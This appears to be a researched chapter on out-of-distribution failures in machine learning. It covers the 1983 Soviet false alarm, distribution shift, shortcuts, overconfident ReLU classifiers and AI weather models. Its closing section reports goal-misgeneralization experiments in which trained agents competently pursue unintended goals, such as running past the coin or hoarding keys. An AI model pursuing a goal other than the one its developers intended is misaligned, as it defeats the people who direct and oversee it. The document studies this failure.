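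Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, offer a physical reconstruction. Near the autumn equinox, the sun, the satellite and the missile fields in Montana could line up so that clouds reflected far more sunlight toward the satellite than usual. If the clouds were high, less air above them would absorb the light. The viewing angle that was supposed to suppress sunlight would then have greatly strengthened it. They call the presence of such clouds a guess. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, writes that a Soviet commission reportedly blamed the software for processing the signal incorrectly in difficult lighting. This is consistent with the reconstruction but doesn't confirm that the clouds were there.

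Petrov told the BBC that a target had to pass 28 or 29 checks, and that he became suspicious because the alert was so strong and clear. His suspicion was reasonable, because the strength of such an alert reflects how well a signal matches what the designers expected of a launch. If reflected sunlight resembles missile exhaust in the features the checks examine, it can pass all of them, and more checks of the same kind would add very little.

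Petrov's crew examined the equipment and software and found no malfunction. But the satellite picture, which operators could view, did not show a launch, and radar operators told him that they had registered no missiles. According to Podvig, Petrov also thought that an attack out of the blue was unlikely and that a real one would involve more than a few missiles, and he knew that the system was new and that false alarms happened. He was still not certain, and later put the odds at 50-50. His reasoning about the number of missiles also depended on luck, since, as Forden points out, the reflections might have produced hundreds of apparent launches instead of five.

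In popular versions of the story, Petrov kept the warning from his superiors and so prevented a nuclear war. Nazir and Imtiaz (2026), in *The Algorithm and the Bomb*, write that he "did not report" and that retaliation would have been almost certain. Messmer (2025), in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, also credits him with saving the world from inadvertent escalation.

Podvig's account differs on both points. The computer sent the alarm up the chain of command automatically, and it appears to have reached the General Staff. Petrov did report to his superiors, and he told them he judged the alarm to be false. Podvig thinks that higher command centers would probably have reached the same conclusion without him. If they had not, they would at most have issued a preliminary command, which made it physically possible to transmit a launch order. Soviet procedure was then to wait for confirmation,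 normally the detection of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. Podvig concludes that people have somewhat exaggerated the danger. He acknowledges that almost no documents on Soviet accidents exist and that most of the evidence comes from memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories, but the popular version has no better evidence.

The Soviet Union later added a satellite in a different orbit, apparently to keep a constant view of the missile fields from a second angle. Forden and his co-authors note that at least one of the two views would then always be free of reflections.

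Both alarms came from conventional software, but they resemble what machine-learning researchers call an out-of-distribution failure, in which a learned model gives a wrong answer to an input from a different source than its training examples. In the warning systems, which had no training examples, the designers' assumptions about the world played a similar role, because the rules worked only in situations that fit those assumptions. In other situations the rules still produced an answer, and in 1983 they gave that answer the highest rating.

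The input need not even look strange. Forden reports that in November 1979, NORAD's computers displayed a massive Soviet attack because someone had mistakenly loaded a training tape designed to look like a real one. Officers cancelled the alert within minutes, after checking the raw data from satellites and radars, which showed no missiles.

### Examples in place of a specification

After the Thule alarm, a reader could check the Air Force's requirement and find that it mentioned meteors but not the moon. The developers of a learned model often have no such document. For the satellite classifier described earlier, they would have a collection of images, each labeled "missile plume", "wildfire" or "sunlit cloud". Each label gives the right output only for its own image. If the collection includes a thousand clouds in ordinary light, nobody can look up whether it also covers a cloud that reflects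 light like a mirror, so there is no clear line between the cases the specification covers and those it leaves out.

One could try to prove that the classifier gives the labeled answer for every training image. In Smith's terms, such a proof would again show relative consistency, here between the classifier and the labels. It would not show whether the labels were right or what the classifier should do with any other input.

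Testers have a related difficulty, because to judge an output they need a reference answer that does not come from the program. Software engineers call a source of such answers an oracle, and the lack of a usable one is the oracle problem. A tester of the temperature monitor can average fifty readings by hand, and a tester of Smith's factoring program can multiply A by B. The oracle problem is common with learned models, since developers often use learning where nobody can write down the rule. Conventional software can have it too, as when scientists write a simulation because they have no other way to find the result.

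Developers usually deal with this by holding some labeled examples out of training and comparing the model's answers with the labels. This gives them reference answers only for the kinds of input they thought to collect. For a new kind of input, somebody has to supply the answer, and how hard that is depends on the question. Whether a flash over Montana was a missile is a question of fact that other sensors or waiting can settle. Petrov told the BBC that he realized after 23 minutes that nothing had happened. The burning gas pipeline is harder because none of the classifier's three answers is right, so the developers would have to decide whether "wildfire" is acceptable.

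People may still disagree afterwards about some questions, such as whether a rival's military exercise justified raising the alert level. The blog post *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) touches on this difficulty when it says that people cannot be certain an AI system's assessment of a situation is correct, "(whatever that means)".

Testers can find some faults without reference answers by comparing a model's outputs for related inputs. If they shift an image by a single pixel or brighten it slightly, the classifier should normally give the same answer, so a different answer suggests a fault. But a classifier that calls a mirror-like cloud a missile in every version of the image would pass this test.

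## What counts as an out-of-distribution input

Whether the mirror-like cloud is unfamiliar depends on which images the classifier's developers collected. Those images came from particular satellites, seasons and viewing angles, and researchers describe such a source as a probability distribution. The training distribution gives each pair of an input $x$ and a right answer $y$ a probability, $P_{\text{train}}(x, y)$. The source of the inputs in use has a distribution of its own. Distribution shift is any difference between them:

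$$P_{\text{train}}(x, y) \neq P_{\text{use}}(x, y)$$

By this definition almost every model in use faces some shift, so it helps to know which part of the distribution has changed. There are two ways to factor the probability of a pair:

$$P(x, y) = P(x)\,P(y \mid x) = P(y)\,P(x \mid y)$$

Here $P(y \mid x)$ is the probability that $y$ is the right answer for the input $x$, and $P(x \mid y)$ is the probability of $x$ among all inputs whose right answer is $y$. The usual kinds of shift are defined in terms of these factors.

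| Kind | What changes | What stays the same | Example for the satellite classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | $P(x)$, how often each input occurs | $P(y \mid x)$ | A new sensor gives grainier images of the same plumes, fires and clouds |
| Label shift | $P(y)$, how common each answer is | $P(x \mid y)$ | Plumes make up half of the training images but almost none of the images in use |
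| Concept shift | $P(y \mid x)$, the right answer for an input | Often $P(x)$ | Analysts decide to label sunlit smoke "sunlit cloud" instead of "wildfire" |
| Semantic shift | The set of right answers | Nothing in particular | A gas pipeline burns, and no class fits it |

Under covariate shift, the correct label is still among the model's options, so a good enough model could keep working. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) points out that a model cannot give a correct label under semantic shift. Some researchers also count label shift and concept shift as semantic.

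Label shift can make a model's results much worse without making any single input unusual, so inspecting inputs one at a time can't reveal the problem. Suppose the classifier raises an alarm for 99% of images that show plumes and 1% of those that don't. If half the images show plumes, 99% of its alarms are correct. If only one image in 10,000 shows a plume, about 1% of its alarms are correct, even though its error rates on both kinds of image are unchanged.

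### Rare inputs and unfamiliar sources

A rare input may come from a region of the training distribution with few examples, whereas an out-of-distribution (OOD) input comes from outside that distribution. Li, Lu and colleagues distinguish OOD detection from outlier detection because an outlier can occur without a change in the source of the data.

A single input is seldom enough to identify its source. Suppose a sensor's readings follow a bell curve with a mean of 20 degrees and a standard deviation of 1. About one reading in 32,000 will be 24 degrees or higher, which is rare but in-distribution. Suppose a faulty replacement then produces the same curve centered on 21. A reading of 20.5 from the replacement is out-of-distribution by definition, even though it is an ordinary value that both sensors produce equally often.

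Even the reading of 24 is not enough to tell which sensor produced it. The faulty sensor is about 33 times as likely as the good one to give that reading, but if only one reading in a thousand comes from the faulty sensor, the chance that this one did is still only about 3%. Calculating that chance also requires knowing the faulty sensor's distribution, and nobody knows the distribution of a truly unfamiliar source. Because a distribution describes a source rather than a single input, it is easier to identify the sensor from many readings. The average of a hundred readings from one sensor varies by only about 0.1 degrees, and the fault shifts that average by a whole degree.

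### Distance from the training data

An input could instead be classified by where it lies relative to the training examples. The convex hull of a set of points contains every weighted average of them. For points on a sheet of paper, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them. Researchers often call prediction inside the hull of the training examples interpolation and prediction outside it extrapolation, and many have assumed that models interpolate well and extrapolate badly.

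Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, found that with realistic data, almost no new input falls inside the convex hull of the training data. In an image, every pixel value is a dimension. If one pixel is brighter than the same pixel in every training image, the whole image lies outside the hull, and more pixels give more ways for this to happen. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) is one of several works to give the geometric reason, which is that the volume of a high-dimensional object concentrates near its boundary. The outer 5% of the radius contains about 10% of the area of a flat disk, but 99.4% of the volume of a 100-dimensional ball.

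The theorem that Balestriero and his co-authors cite concerns $N$ points drawn evenly from a ball in $d$ dimensions. As $d$ grows, the chance that a new point falls inside the hull of the others approaches 1 if

$$N > \frac{2^{d/2}}{d}$$

and approaches 0 if $N$ is smaller. For 100 dimensions the threshold is about 11 trillion points. An image in ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled photographs, has 150,528 dimensions.

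Real photographs vary in far fewer ways than their pixels could, but this reduces the number of examples needed less than one might expect. That number still grew exponentially when the researchers drew their points from a single curve that bent through many dimensions. They also tested the 512 numbers that a trained network produces for each image. When they kept 10 of those numbers, chosen at random, 90% of ImageNet test images fell inside the hull of the training images. The share fell to 26% with 20 numbers and to 1% with 30.

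Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, replied that the activity of a network's last hidden layer occupies a space of few dimensions. After compressing the activity to that space, he found most test samples inside the hull, but he concluded that being inside did not seem to be the relevant criterion. Both sides therefore reject the hull as a guide to performance. If OOD meant falling outside the hull in pixel space, nearly every test image that a good classifier gets right would count as OOD.

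Human judgments of similarity do not provide the missing measure either. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) reviews cases in which changes too small for people to notice completely altered a network's answer. Photographs covered with a checkerboard of light and dark squares look bizarre to people, but in *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025), one large network still classified 88.2% of them correctly.

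Calling a single input "out-of-distribution" can mean that it came from a different sensor, hospital or year than the training data, which someone can check from records. It can also mean that the input scores as unusual on a chosen measure, though it may score as ordinary on another. In both senses, an input is out-of-distribution only relative to other data, and the model may still answer correctly.

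### Shortcuts and underspecification

Models often fail under distribution shift because they rely on a cue that predicted the answer in training and no longer does. Geirhos and his co-authors call such a rule a shortcut if it works on test data from the training distribution but fails on data from other distributions. They trained a small network to distinguish pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The training stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement. When the researchers moved the shapes to other positions, it did no better than guessing, because it had learned to classify the pictures by position.

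At least three rules fit those training pictures: the shape, the position, and the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. Testing the network on more pictures of the same kind could not show which rule it was using. Other networks have failed to recognize cows on a beach after training on cows in grassland, or have labeled empty green hills as a herd of grazing sheep. A pneumonia detector performed well on X-rays from several hospitals but surprisingly badly on X-rays from new hospitals. It had learned to identify the hospital, for example from a metal token visible on the scan, which helped it predict pneumonia because the disease was more common among patients at some hospitals than at others.

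Models that control machines can also fail on unfamiliar inputs. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes a drone-racing system that beat the Swiss champion by half a second. After a small change to the track, human champions easily outperformed it.

Geirhos and colleagues stress that collecting more data of the same sort does not remove shortcuts. Cows stand on grass most of the time, so ten times as many photographs will include roughly ten times as many cows on grass. Developers would need photographs that break the association between cows and grass.

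Training data can also fit many different rules equally well. Suppose a model computes $y = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$, and in every training example $x_1$, $x_2$ and the correct answer are equal. Any weights with $w_1 + w_2 = 1$ fit perfectly. On a new input with $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 0$, the model will output $w_1$, which could be any number. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified when it could return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. They trained models that differed only in arbitrary choices, such as the random seed that sets the initial parameters. The models performed similarly on ordinary tests but differently on tests of unusual conditions, in applications that included medical imaging, language and patient records.

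Underspecification differs from a case in which the training data favor the wrong rule. One cancer classifier was trained on photographs in which doctors had drawn ink marks around suspicious skin lesions. The marks could carry information from the examination that the lesion's image lacked, so the highest-scoring model had to use them, and every retrained copy should have the same defect. With underspecification, each copy may have a different defect. A good rule may even be among the candidates, but developers can't identify it from ordinary test scores.

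### Gradual and sudden decline

In *Estimating the Brittleness of AI*, Lohn (2020) disputed both parts of the common claim that AI is "brittle", meaning that it works very well within some limits and breaks outside them. Even on familiar images, the best classifiers at the time made errors more than once in 100 uses, far too often for most safety-critical parts. Lohn also found that accuracy mostly declined gradually outside the familiar range.

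Lohn took 1,000 ImageNet photographs and degraded them in ten ways, including blur, noise, darkening and covering part of the picture, at ten strengths each. He ran five networks on the degraded images without retraining them. Under one kind of blur, accuracy fell roughly in a straight line and then leveled off well above chance. Accuracy fell more steeply in other cases, and networks that performed well with noise could do badly with changes in brightness. Scattered small patches lowered every network's accuracy more than one large patch that hid about the same area.

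Lohn drew a similar conclusion from published results for a speech recognizer, Deep Speech 2. It got 5% of words wrong on clean recordings of people reading aloud and 23% wrong on Indian-accented English, on which human listeners got 22% wrong. On speech with real background noise, it got 22% wrong and human listeners got 12% wrong. He acknowledged that some of these accents and noises may have been in the training data.

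A smooth decline in average accuracy can come from abrupt failures on individual images. As one photograph is blurred more, the classifier's answer switches at some point from "dog" to something else. If different photographs switch at different blur strengths, accuracy averaged over many images declines smoothly.

Li, Hong and colleagues (2023) later found, in *Robustness May be More Brittle than We Think*, that even the average can drop suddenly. They added ten levels of noise to images of handwritten digits, trained networks on clean images and those with the lowest level of noise, then picked the networks that did best at level 4. The table gives the selected networks' accuracy under standard training; guessing would score about 10%.

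| Network | Noise level 4 | Noise level 5 | Noise level 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network | 77.8% | 47.7% | 26.5% |
| ResNet-50, a much larger network | 97.4% | 84.0% | 54.8% |

Accuracy under one method designed to make models more robust fell by half between levels 4 and 5. The researchers examined which parts of the images influenced the answers and found that standard training had favored small local details, which stop being useful beyond a certain amount of noise. A tester who stopped at level 4 would have had little reason to expect the drop, so Lohn's finding does not justify extending a curve beyond its last measured point.

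### Removing strong cyclones from the training data

In most studies, nobody knows exactly how far the test inputs are from the training data. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, controlled this distance by choosing what went into the training data. "Gray swan" is their term for weather that is physically possible but too rare to appear in the training record. They used FourCastNet, a network that predicts the state of the atmosphere six hours ahead and makes longer forecasts by taking its own output as input. Their data covered 1979 to 2015 and came from ERA5, a reconstruction of past global weather.

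Lower central air pressure means a stronger cyclone. The researchers trained five networks on each of five training sets, for 25 in all. They tested the networks on 20 Category 5 cyclones from 2018 to 2023, whose central pressure in ERA5 fell below 970 hectopascals (hPa).

| Training set | What the researchers removed | Forecasts of Category 5 storms |
|---|---|---|
| Full | Nothing | Fairly good, though somewhat too weak |
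| Random | A quarter of the samples, but no strong cyclones | About the same as Full |
| No strong cyclones | Every sample with tropical pressure below 988 hPa, also a quarter | Pressure barely fell below 980 hPa |
| None in the Western Pacific | Such samples from that basin only | Many of that basin's storms well below 970 hPa |
| None in the North Atlantic | Such samples from that basin only | Many of that basin's storms well below 970 hPa |

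For Hurricane Lee in 2023, the researchers ran 255 forecasts per training set by varying the starting conditions. Almost all forecasts from the networks trained on the full and random sets reached Category 5. In every forecast from the networks trained without strong cyclones, the storm weakened at first and stayed above 980 hPa for all five days. When the researchers started these networks from storms stronger than any in their training data, the forecasts moved back toward the intensities in that data. The result was a plausible forecast of a moderate storm, with "no signal that its forecast is inaccurate". These networks scored about the same as the others on global weather and cyclone paths, so a standard evaluation would not have exposed the defect.

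Networks trained without strong storms from one ocean could still forecast them there if they had trained on strong storms from other oceans. For 3 of 13 Western Pacific storms, they did about as well as the networks with full data. This surprised the researchers, because the inputs implicitly reveal location. But the mid-latitude storms in every training set did not help, even though some had pressures just as low. Those storms form by a different physical process and have a different relationship between wind and pressure.

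Some of the same researchers studied a real storm in *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2026). In April 2024, Dubai received 60 millimeters of rain in 12 hours, averaged over a large area, while the most in the training data for that area was 33. Two AI models forecast more than 50 millimeters five days ahead, and a third stayed below 33. The researchers attribute the successes to similar, equally heavy storms elsewhere in the training data, and found no evidence that the models had extrapolated from weaker ones. They did not retrain the models without the similar storms because it would have cost too much, so this evidence is less direct than that from the cyclone experiment. The storm's rainfall was out of distribution for Dubai but well within the distribution for the Northern Hemisphere, so whether an input counts as out of distribution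 can depend on the measure chosen.

Despite the cyclone result, newer models have done well on record-breaking weather. Part of the earlier pessimism came from how researchers scored forecasts. If temperatures of 38, 40 and 42 degrees are equally likely, a model trained to minimize squared error should forecast 40. A researcher who scores only the days that reached 42 will then find every forecast two degrees too low. *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) avoided this by testing models that forecast a range of outcomes and by including days without records. Most of the AI systems' scores for heat and cold records in 2022 beat those of Europe's leading physics-based system. The advantage grew as temperatures exceeded the heat record by more, but for wind it shrank as the margin increased. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on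 record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) found that 39% to 45% of heat records exceeded every forecast in the physics-based set, against 9% to 21% for the AI models.

However, these are records for only one place and month, and as in Dubai, hotter weather may be common elsewhere in the training data. Scoring cannot explain the cyclone result, because Sun and his co-authors scored all 25 networks the same way and changed only the data. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) tested newer models whose training data included strong cyclones. For about 90% of the 2025 storms they scored, the best model located the storm more accurately than the physics-based system did, but it still underestimated peak winds. According to *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI*, another system now forecasts intensity better than specialized physics-based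 models. Its developers achieved this by adding a dedicated cyclone database to its training data.

### Training on most of the web

If examples from elsewhere can substitute for missing local ones, a large enough collection might leave very little that is unfamiliar. Image models trained on billions of web pictures score far better on older robustness tests such as ImageNet-C, which adds noise, blur and similar damage to photographs. But Li, Klein and colleagues searched LAION, a web collection, and easily found pictures with the same kinds of damage. High scores on ImageNet-C may therefore mean only that the damage is no longer unfamiliar.

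Researchers designed six distortions that they expected to be very rare online, such as rebuilding a photograph as a mosaic of other pictures or covering it with unrelated stickers. A large network trained on web images correctly classified 99.8% of clean images, but only 45.2% of mosaics and 24.6% of images covered with stickers. Further training on the same distortions raised the last two figures to 80.6% and 67.4%, so the distorted images still contained enough information to classify most of them.

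Web-scale training did better in the comparison with people. In a laboratory, 19 volunteers classified the distorted images after viewing each for two and a half seconds. The best models roughly matched the best person on three distortions and did much better on the other three, including the stickers. A few years earlier, people had easily outperformed models in such comparisons. But models and people still made mistakes on largely different images, so a person's sense of which images are hard is a poor guide to where a model will fail.

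One part of their argument is circular. They take the low scores as evidence that the new distortions are further from the web data, then use the same distortions to measure how well models handle unfamiliar images. A separate comparison of image features supports their claim, since it found the new images further from LAION than the old ones, but it can't establish that nothing similar exists among hundreds of millions of pictures. The distortions are also public now, so newer models may have trained on them.

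A model trained on web-scale data can also be sensitive to small changes that are rare online. CLIP was trained on web images and their captions. When Li, Hong and colleagues adapted it to new tasks, it sometimes became nearly perfect at them. A mild shift that was rare in its original training data then reduced its accuracy more than it reduced the accuracy of networks trained from scratch.

Broader data therefore leaves fewer unfamiliar inputs but makes them harder to identify. Developers could look through a few thousand satellite images for mirror-like clouds, but nobody can look through billions of pictures. Some gaps would also remain however much data was collected. A missile-warning model trained on every satellite image ever taken would have examples of single test launches but none of a large nuclear attack, and the cyclone experiment gives little reason to assume that the model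 could recognize such an attack from what it had learned about single launches.

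## Why learned models fail without warning

When cyclone networks trained without strong storms were given strong ones, they forecast moderate storms, and nothing in their output showed that the forecasts were wrong. Avižienis and colleagues call this an unsignaled failure. In a signaled failure, a mechanism in the system checks the output and warns the user of the problem. That mechanism can also fail by raising a false alarm or missing a real failure.

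A silent failure, as the term is used here, is an unsignaled failure: a wrong output that looks like a right one. Avižienis and colleagues use the phrase for a component that stops producing output altogether, and they call a system "fail-silent" if, to an acceptable extent, it fails only in that way. A temperature monitor with a blank screen has failed silently in their sense, while one that shows 75 degrees in a 90-degree room has failed silently in the sense used here. The wrong reading is more dangerous, because anyone who sees a blank screen will look for another thermometer.

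### Conditions that somebody wrote down

Programmers have several ways to make a failure noticeable.

| Mechanism | Condition that must hold | Example in the temperature monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Type check | A value is of the expected kind | The program refuses the word "ninety" where a number belongs |
| Range check | A value lies within set limits | The program refuses a reading of 5,000 degrees |
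| Exception | An operation can be completed | Dividing by zero interrupts the calculation |
| Assertion | A statement the programmer believes is always true at that point | The program stops unless it has exactly sixty readings |
| Memory protection | A program uses only its own memory | The operating system ends the program, which users see as a crash |
| Watchdog timer | The program reports back within a set time | A separate circuit restarts the computer after five seconds without a new average |

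Of these, only the assertion would have caught the ten missing readings, because the false average of 75 was a number, was within range, and arrived on time.

Each of these mechanisms depends on a condition that a person wrote down. That person may have worked on the programming language or the operating system, so a program can crash on a fault its own programmers never considered. The condition can also be far simpler than a full specification; for example, a check that counts to sixty doesn't need the room's temperature.

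Much conventional software fails without a signal because nobody wrote a check for the relevant condition, as with the monitor and the Patriot battery at Dhahran. Running a second copy of the program does not replace the missing check, because the copy makes the same mistake, as the loss of Ariane 5 showed. *Planning for Mistakes*, a chapter of a textbook on machine learning systems, points out that a trained model usually repeats its mistakes too, and that models trained on the same data tend to make the same ones.

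The satellite classifier has a few of these checks. The software around it rejects images of the wrong size, but it accepts random static or an image of a burning pipeline if the size is right. Checking that the output contains valid probabilities would achieve little, because softmax always produces them.

A more useful check would have to separate right answers from wrong ones. *Planning for Mistakes* notes that if developers could easily detect wrong predictions, they might not need the model. They can still write checks that catch some errors, such as a forecast of negative rainfall. But a wrong forecast of a moderate cyclone would pass almost any such check, because moderate cyclones are common.

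### Confidence far from the training data

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that, for a large class of networks, a classifier's confidence rises once the input is far enough from the training data. A drop in confidence therefore can't be relied on to warn that an input is unfamiliar.

A ReLU (rectified linear unit) leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Everything else in such a network is a weighted sum or something similarly simple. As long as no unit switches between zero and positive, the scores change at a constant rate as the input moves in a straight line. The network therefore divides the space of inputs into a finite number of regions with flat sides, and within each region its scores are

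$$f(x) = Vx + a$$

where the matrix $V$ and the vector $a$ are constant. Each class has its own row $v_k$ in $V$ and its own constant $a_k$.

Now take an input $x$ and multiply it by a growing number $\alpha$, so that it moves outward in a straight line. The regions are convex, which means that a straight path cannot leave one and come back to it. Since there are only finitely many, the path must eventually enter a region that it never leaves. From there on, the gap between the scores of two classes $k$ and $j$ is

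$$f_k(\alpha x) - f_j(\alpha x) = \alpha\,(v_k - v_j)\cdot x + (a_k - a_j)$$

The first term grows in proportion to $\alpha$, while the second stays fixed. Softmax depends only on these gaps, so the probability of the leading class approaches 1:

$$\lim_{\alpha \to \infty} \frac{e^{f_k(\alpha x)}}{\sum_{j} e^{f_j(\alpha x)}} = 1$$

With two classes, the confidence is $1/(1 + e^{-g})$, where $g$ is the gap. Suppose the input is already in its final region, the constants are equal, and the gap is 0.5.

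| Input multiplied by | Score gap | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 62.2% |
| 2 | 1 | 73.1% |
| 10 | 5 | 99.3% |
| 20 | 10 | 99.995% |

The network has no more evidence for its answer in the last row than in the first.

The theorem applies to networks that use ReLUs or a close variant, together with standard layers that keep the scores piecewise linear. No two classes may have identical rows in $V$, because the gap between their scores would then not grow. Hein and his co-authors think a normally trained network would hardly ever violate this condition. The result holds for almost every direction, except those in which the leading classes tie exactly. The inputs must also be able to grow without limit, so the theorem does not apply directly to images, whose pixel values lie between fixed limits for black and white.

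Hein and colleagues multiplied images of random noise until a network was 99.9% confident about them. The factor required was typically only 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits and 8.1 for one trained on small photographs. Most of the enlarged images had impossible pixel values, but after the researchers moved those values back into the valid range, more than 98% of the images still received over 95% confidence in each of the four networks tested. No ordinary camera would take such pictures, but they are valid images, and a rule that discards low-confidence answers would keep the networks' answers to them.

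Whether softmax gives high confidence far from the training examples depends on how the scores behave. Hein and colleagues also analyzed an older design, the radial basis function network, which computes its scores from bell-shaped bumps centered on the training examples. Far from all the examples, every bump is close to zero, so the scores are nearly equal and each of three classes gets a probability of about one third. The researchers called finding neural networks with a similar guarantee a very important open problem. They trained ordinary networks to have low confidence on noise, which raised the necessary factor for the digit network from 1.5 to about 3 × 10¹⁵, but the theorem still applied.

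Many newer networks replace the ReLU with a smooth function called GELU. A single GELU unit grows in one direction and flattens out in the other, but a whole network can grow in both. In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) trained small networks to compute $x^2$ for values between −3 and 3. Beyond that range, the outputs of 14 of the 15 GELU networks kept growing in a straight line in both directions, because each network contained units that grew in opposite directions. These networks output a number instead of a class, so the experiment does not extend the theorem to GELU classifiers, though it gives little reason to expect GELU to remove the problem. Normalization layers, also common now, may make more difference because they limit how large the network's internal values can get.

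### Unfamiliar inputs that resemble familiar ones

The theorem does not cover the burning pipeline, which would appear in an ordinary image from the usual sensor. A classifier can give confident answers to such inputs for another reason: it learns only what it needs to separate its own classes. In their critique of out-of-distribution detection, Li and colleagues give the example of an airplane shown to a classifier of cats and dogs. If the airplane happens to have a feature that distinguishes cats from dogs, the classifier may confidently answer "cat". They also trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. Its internal representations of dogs overlapped heavily with those of cats, because its training had not required it to distinguish the two.

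The satellite classifier might have learned to separate plumes from wildfires by the plumes' narrow shape and steady heat. A burning pipeline could have both, and training would not have required the network to learn what a pipeline looks like.

Dietterich and Guyer (2022), in *The Familiarity Hypothesis*, propose that image classifiers respond to the absence of familiar features, not the presence of new ones. They trained a network on six of the ten classes in a standard set of small photographs. On average, images from those six classes strongly activated about ten features in the network's last hidden layer, while images from the other four activated about six. A class's score is a weighted sum of these features, so unfamiliar objects tend to get lower scores. But if an object has the familiar features, adding something new doesn't lower its score. In a second experiment, with larger photographs,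 familiar features in some unfamiliar objects added more to the leading score than they did in a typical familiar object.

A classifier tends to confuse new categories with similar known ones, and to do so with high confidence. *From Coarse to Fine-Grained Open-Set Recognition* (Lang, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues, 2024) calls this the "familiarity trap" and gives the example of a poisonous mushroom that resembles an edible species from the training data. Similarity to the old data usually helps when developers adapt a model to a new task, but here it makes the error harder to notice.

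Hein and colleagues' measurements for the digit network mostly fit this account.

| Images | Average confidence |
|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (familiar) | 99.1% |
| Handwritten letters | 82.1% |
| Items of clothing | 65.4% |
| Gray photographs | 49.2% |
| Random noise | 46.3% |

A few letters look like digits, which explains part of the second figure. But with ten classes, a network with no information should have a confidence of about 10%, and even noise received more than four times that. Noise does not always receive the lower confidence. A network trained on photographs was more confident about noise (82.5%) than about photographs of unfamiliar things (76.4%).

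### When confidence does fall

The drop in confidence down the table is part of a wider pattern, and it counts against the claim that unfamiliar inputs produce no signal. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found that as inputs become less like the training data, a network's predictions often drift toward the answer that would do best on the training data if the network had to give the same answer for every input. For a classifier, that answer is a set of probabilities matching each class's share of the training data. If plumes, wildfires and clouds were equally common in that data, the satellite classifier would drift toward one third for each. The researchers observed this on eight datasets of images and text, with several kinds of network.

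They traced the effect to the network's later layers. Those layers respond strongly to patterns in the training data. An unfamiliar input contains fewer of these patterns, so its signal shrinks from layer to layer. The output then depends mainly on the biases, which are constants the network adds regardless of the input, and they produce an output close to the best constant answer.

This is compatible with the ReLU theorem because Hein and colleagues considered inputs that grow without limit, while Kang and colleagues used inputs of ordinary size that were noisy, rotated or in a different style, such as sketches instead of photographs. The drift is only a tendency, and Kang and colleagues found exceptions, including adversarial inputs, which are deliberately altered to cause a wrong answer. They also say they cannot yet predict when the drift will occur or how strong it will be, so an engineer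 couldn't rely on it.

A large drop in confidence has no effect unless the system uses it, and a standard classifier still returns the highest-scoring class. Kang and colleagues compared a standard classifier with a network that predicted a reward for each possible action: 1 for the right class, −4 for a wrong one, and 0 for declining to answer. With ten equally common classes, a blind guess earns 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 4 = −3.5 on average. As the images became noisier, the predicted rewards drifted toward −3.5 for every class and 0 for declining, so the network declined more often. The standard classifier almost never declined. The two behaved differently because a person had specified the penalty for a wrong answer.

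A model that outputs only a single number, such as a pressure, gives no indication of its uncertainty. If its output drifts toward the average of its training data, the result looks like an ordinary answer. Rocha and colleagues consider this more dangerous in some respects than output that grows without limit, because people are less likely to suspect a middling value. Some of Kang and colleagues' networks predicted a spread as well as a value, and the spread widened on unfamiliar inputs.

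### Capable agents with the wrong goal

Some failures look like skilled behavior. In reinforcement learning, developers train an agent by rewarding what it achieves instead of showing it the right output for each input. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent this way on a video game in which it had to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent still avoided the obstacles but generally ran past the coin to the end.

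"Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning" defines goal misgeneralization as a failure in which an agent keeps its abilities in unfamiliar conditions but acts as if it had a different goal. In one experiment, an agent learned to play a game in which "reach the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward in every training level, so the reward did not distinguish between the two goals. When the coin was moved, the agent still played competently but went right instead of to the coin. In a capability failure, it would have gotten stuck or run into an enemy. Putting the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem.

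In another game, the agent earned rewards by opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Keys were scarce in training. When the researchers made them plentiful, the agent routinely collected all of them before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys were useless. A third agent had learned to find a yellow line in a maze. When it had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem, it went to the gem 89% of the time. In this case, the training data do not determine which choice is wrong, and only the developers could say which one they had wanted.

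The word "goal" can suggest more than these experiments show. Under Langosco and colleagues' definition, an agent has misgeneralized its goal if it earns little of the intended reward and its path is more probable under a mixture of agents that each pursue some reward than under a mixture of mechanisms that pursue none. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) extends the idea beyond reinforcement learning and states that the model need not have any inner representation of a goal or "desire" to pursue it. It also requires that the model be capable of achieving the intended goal in the new conditions.

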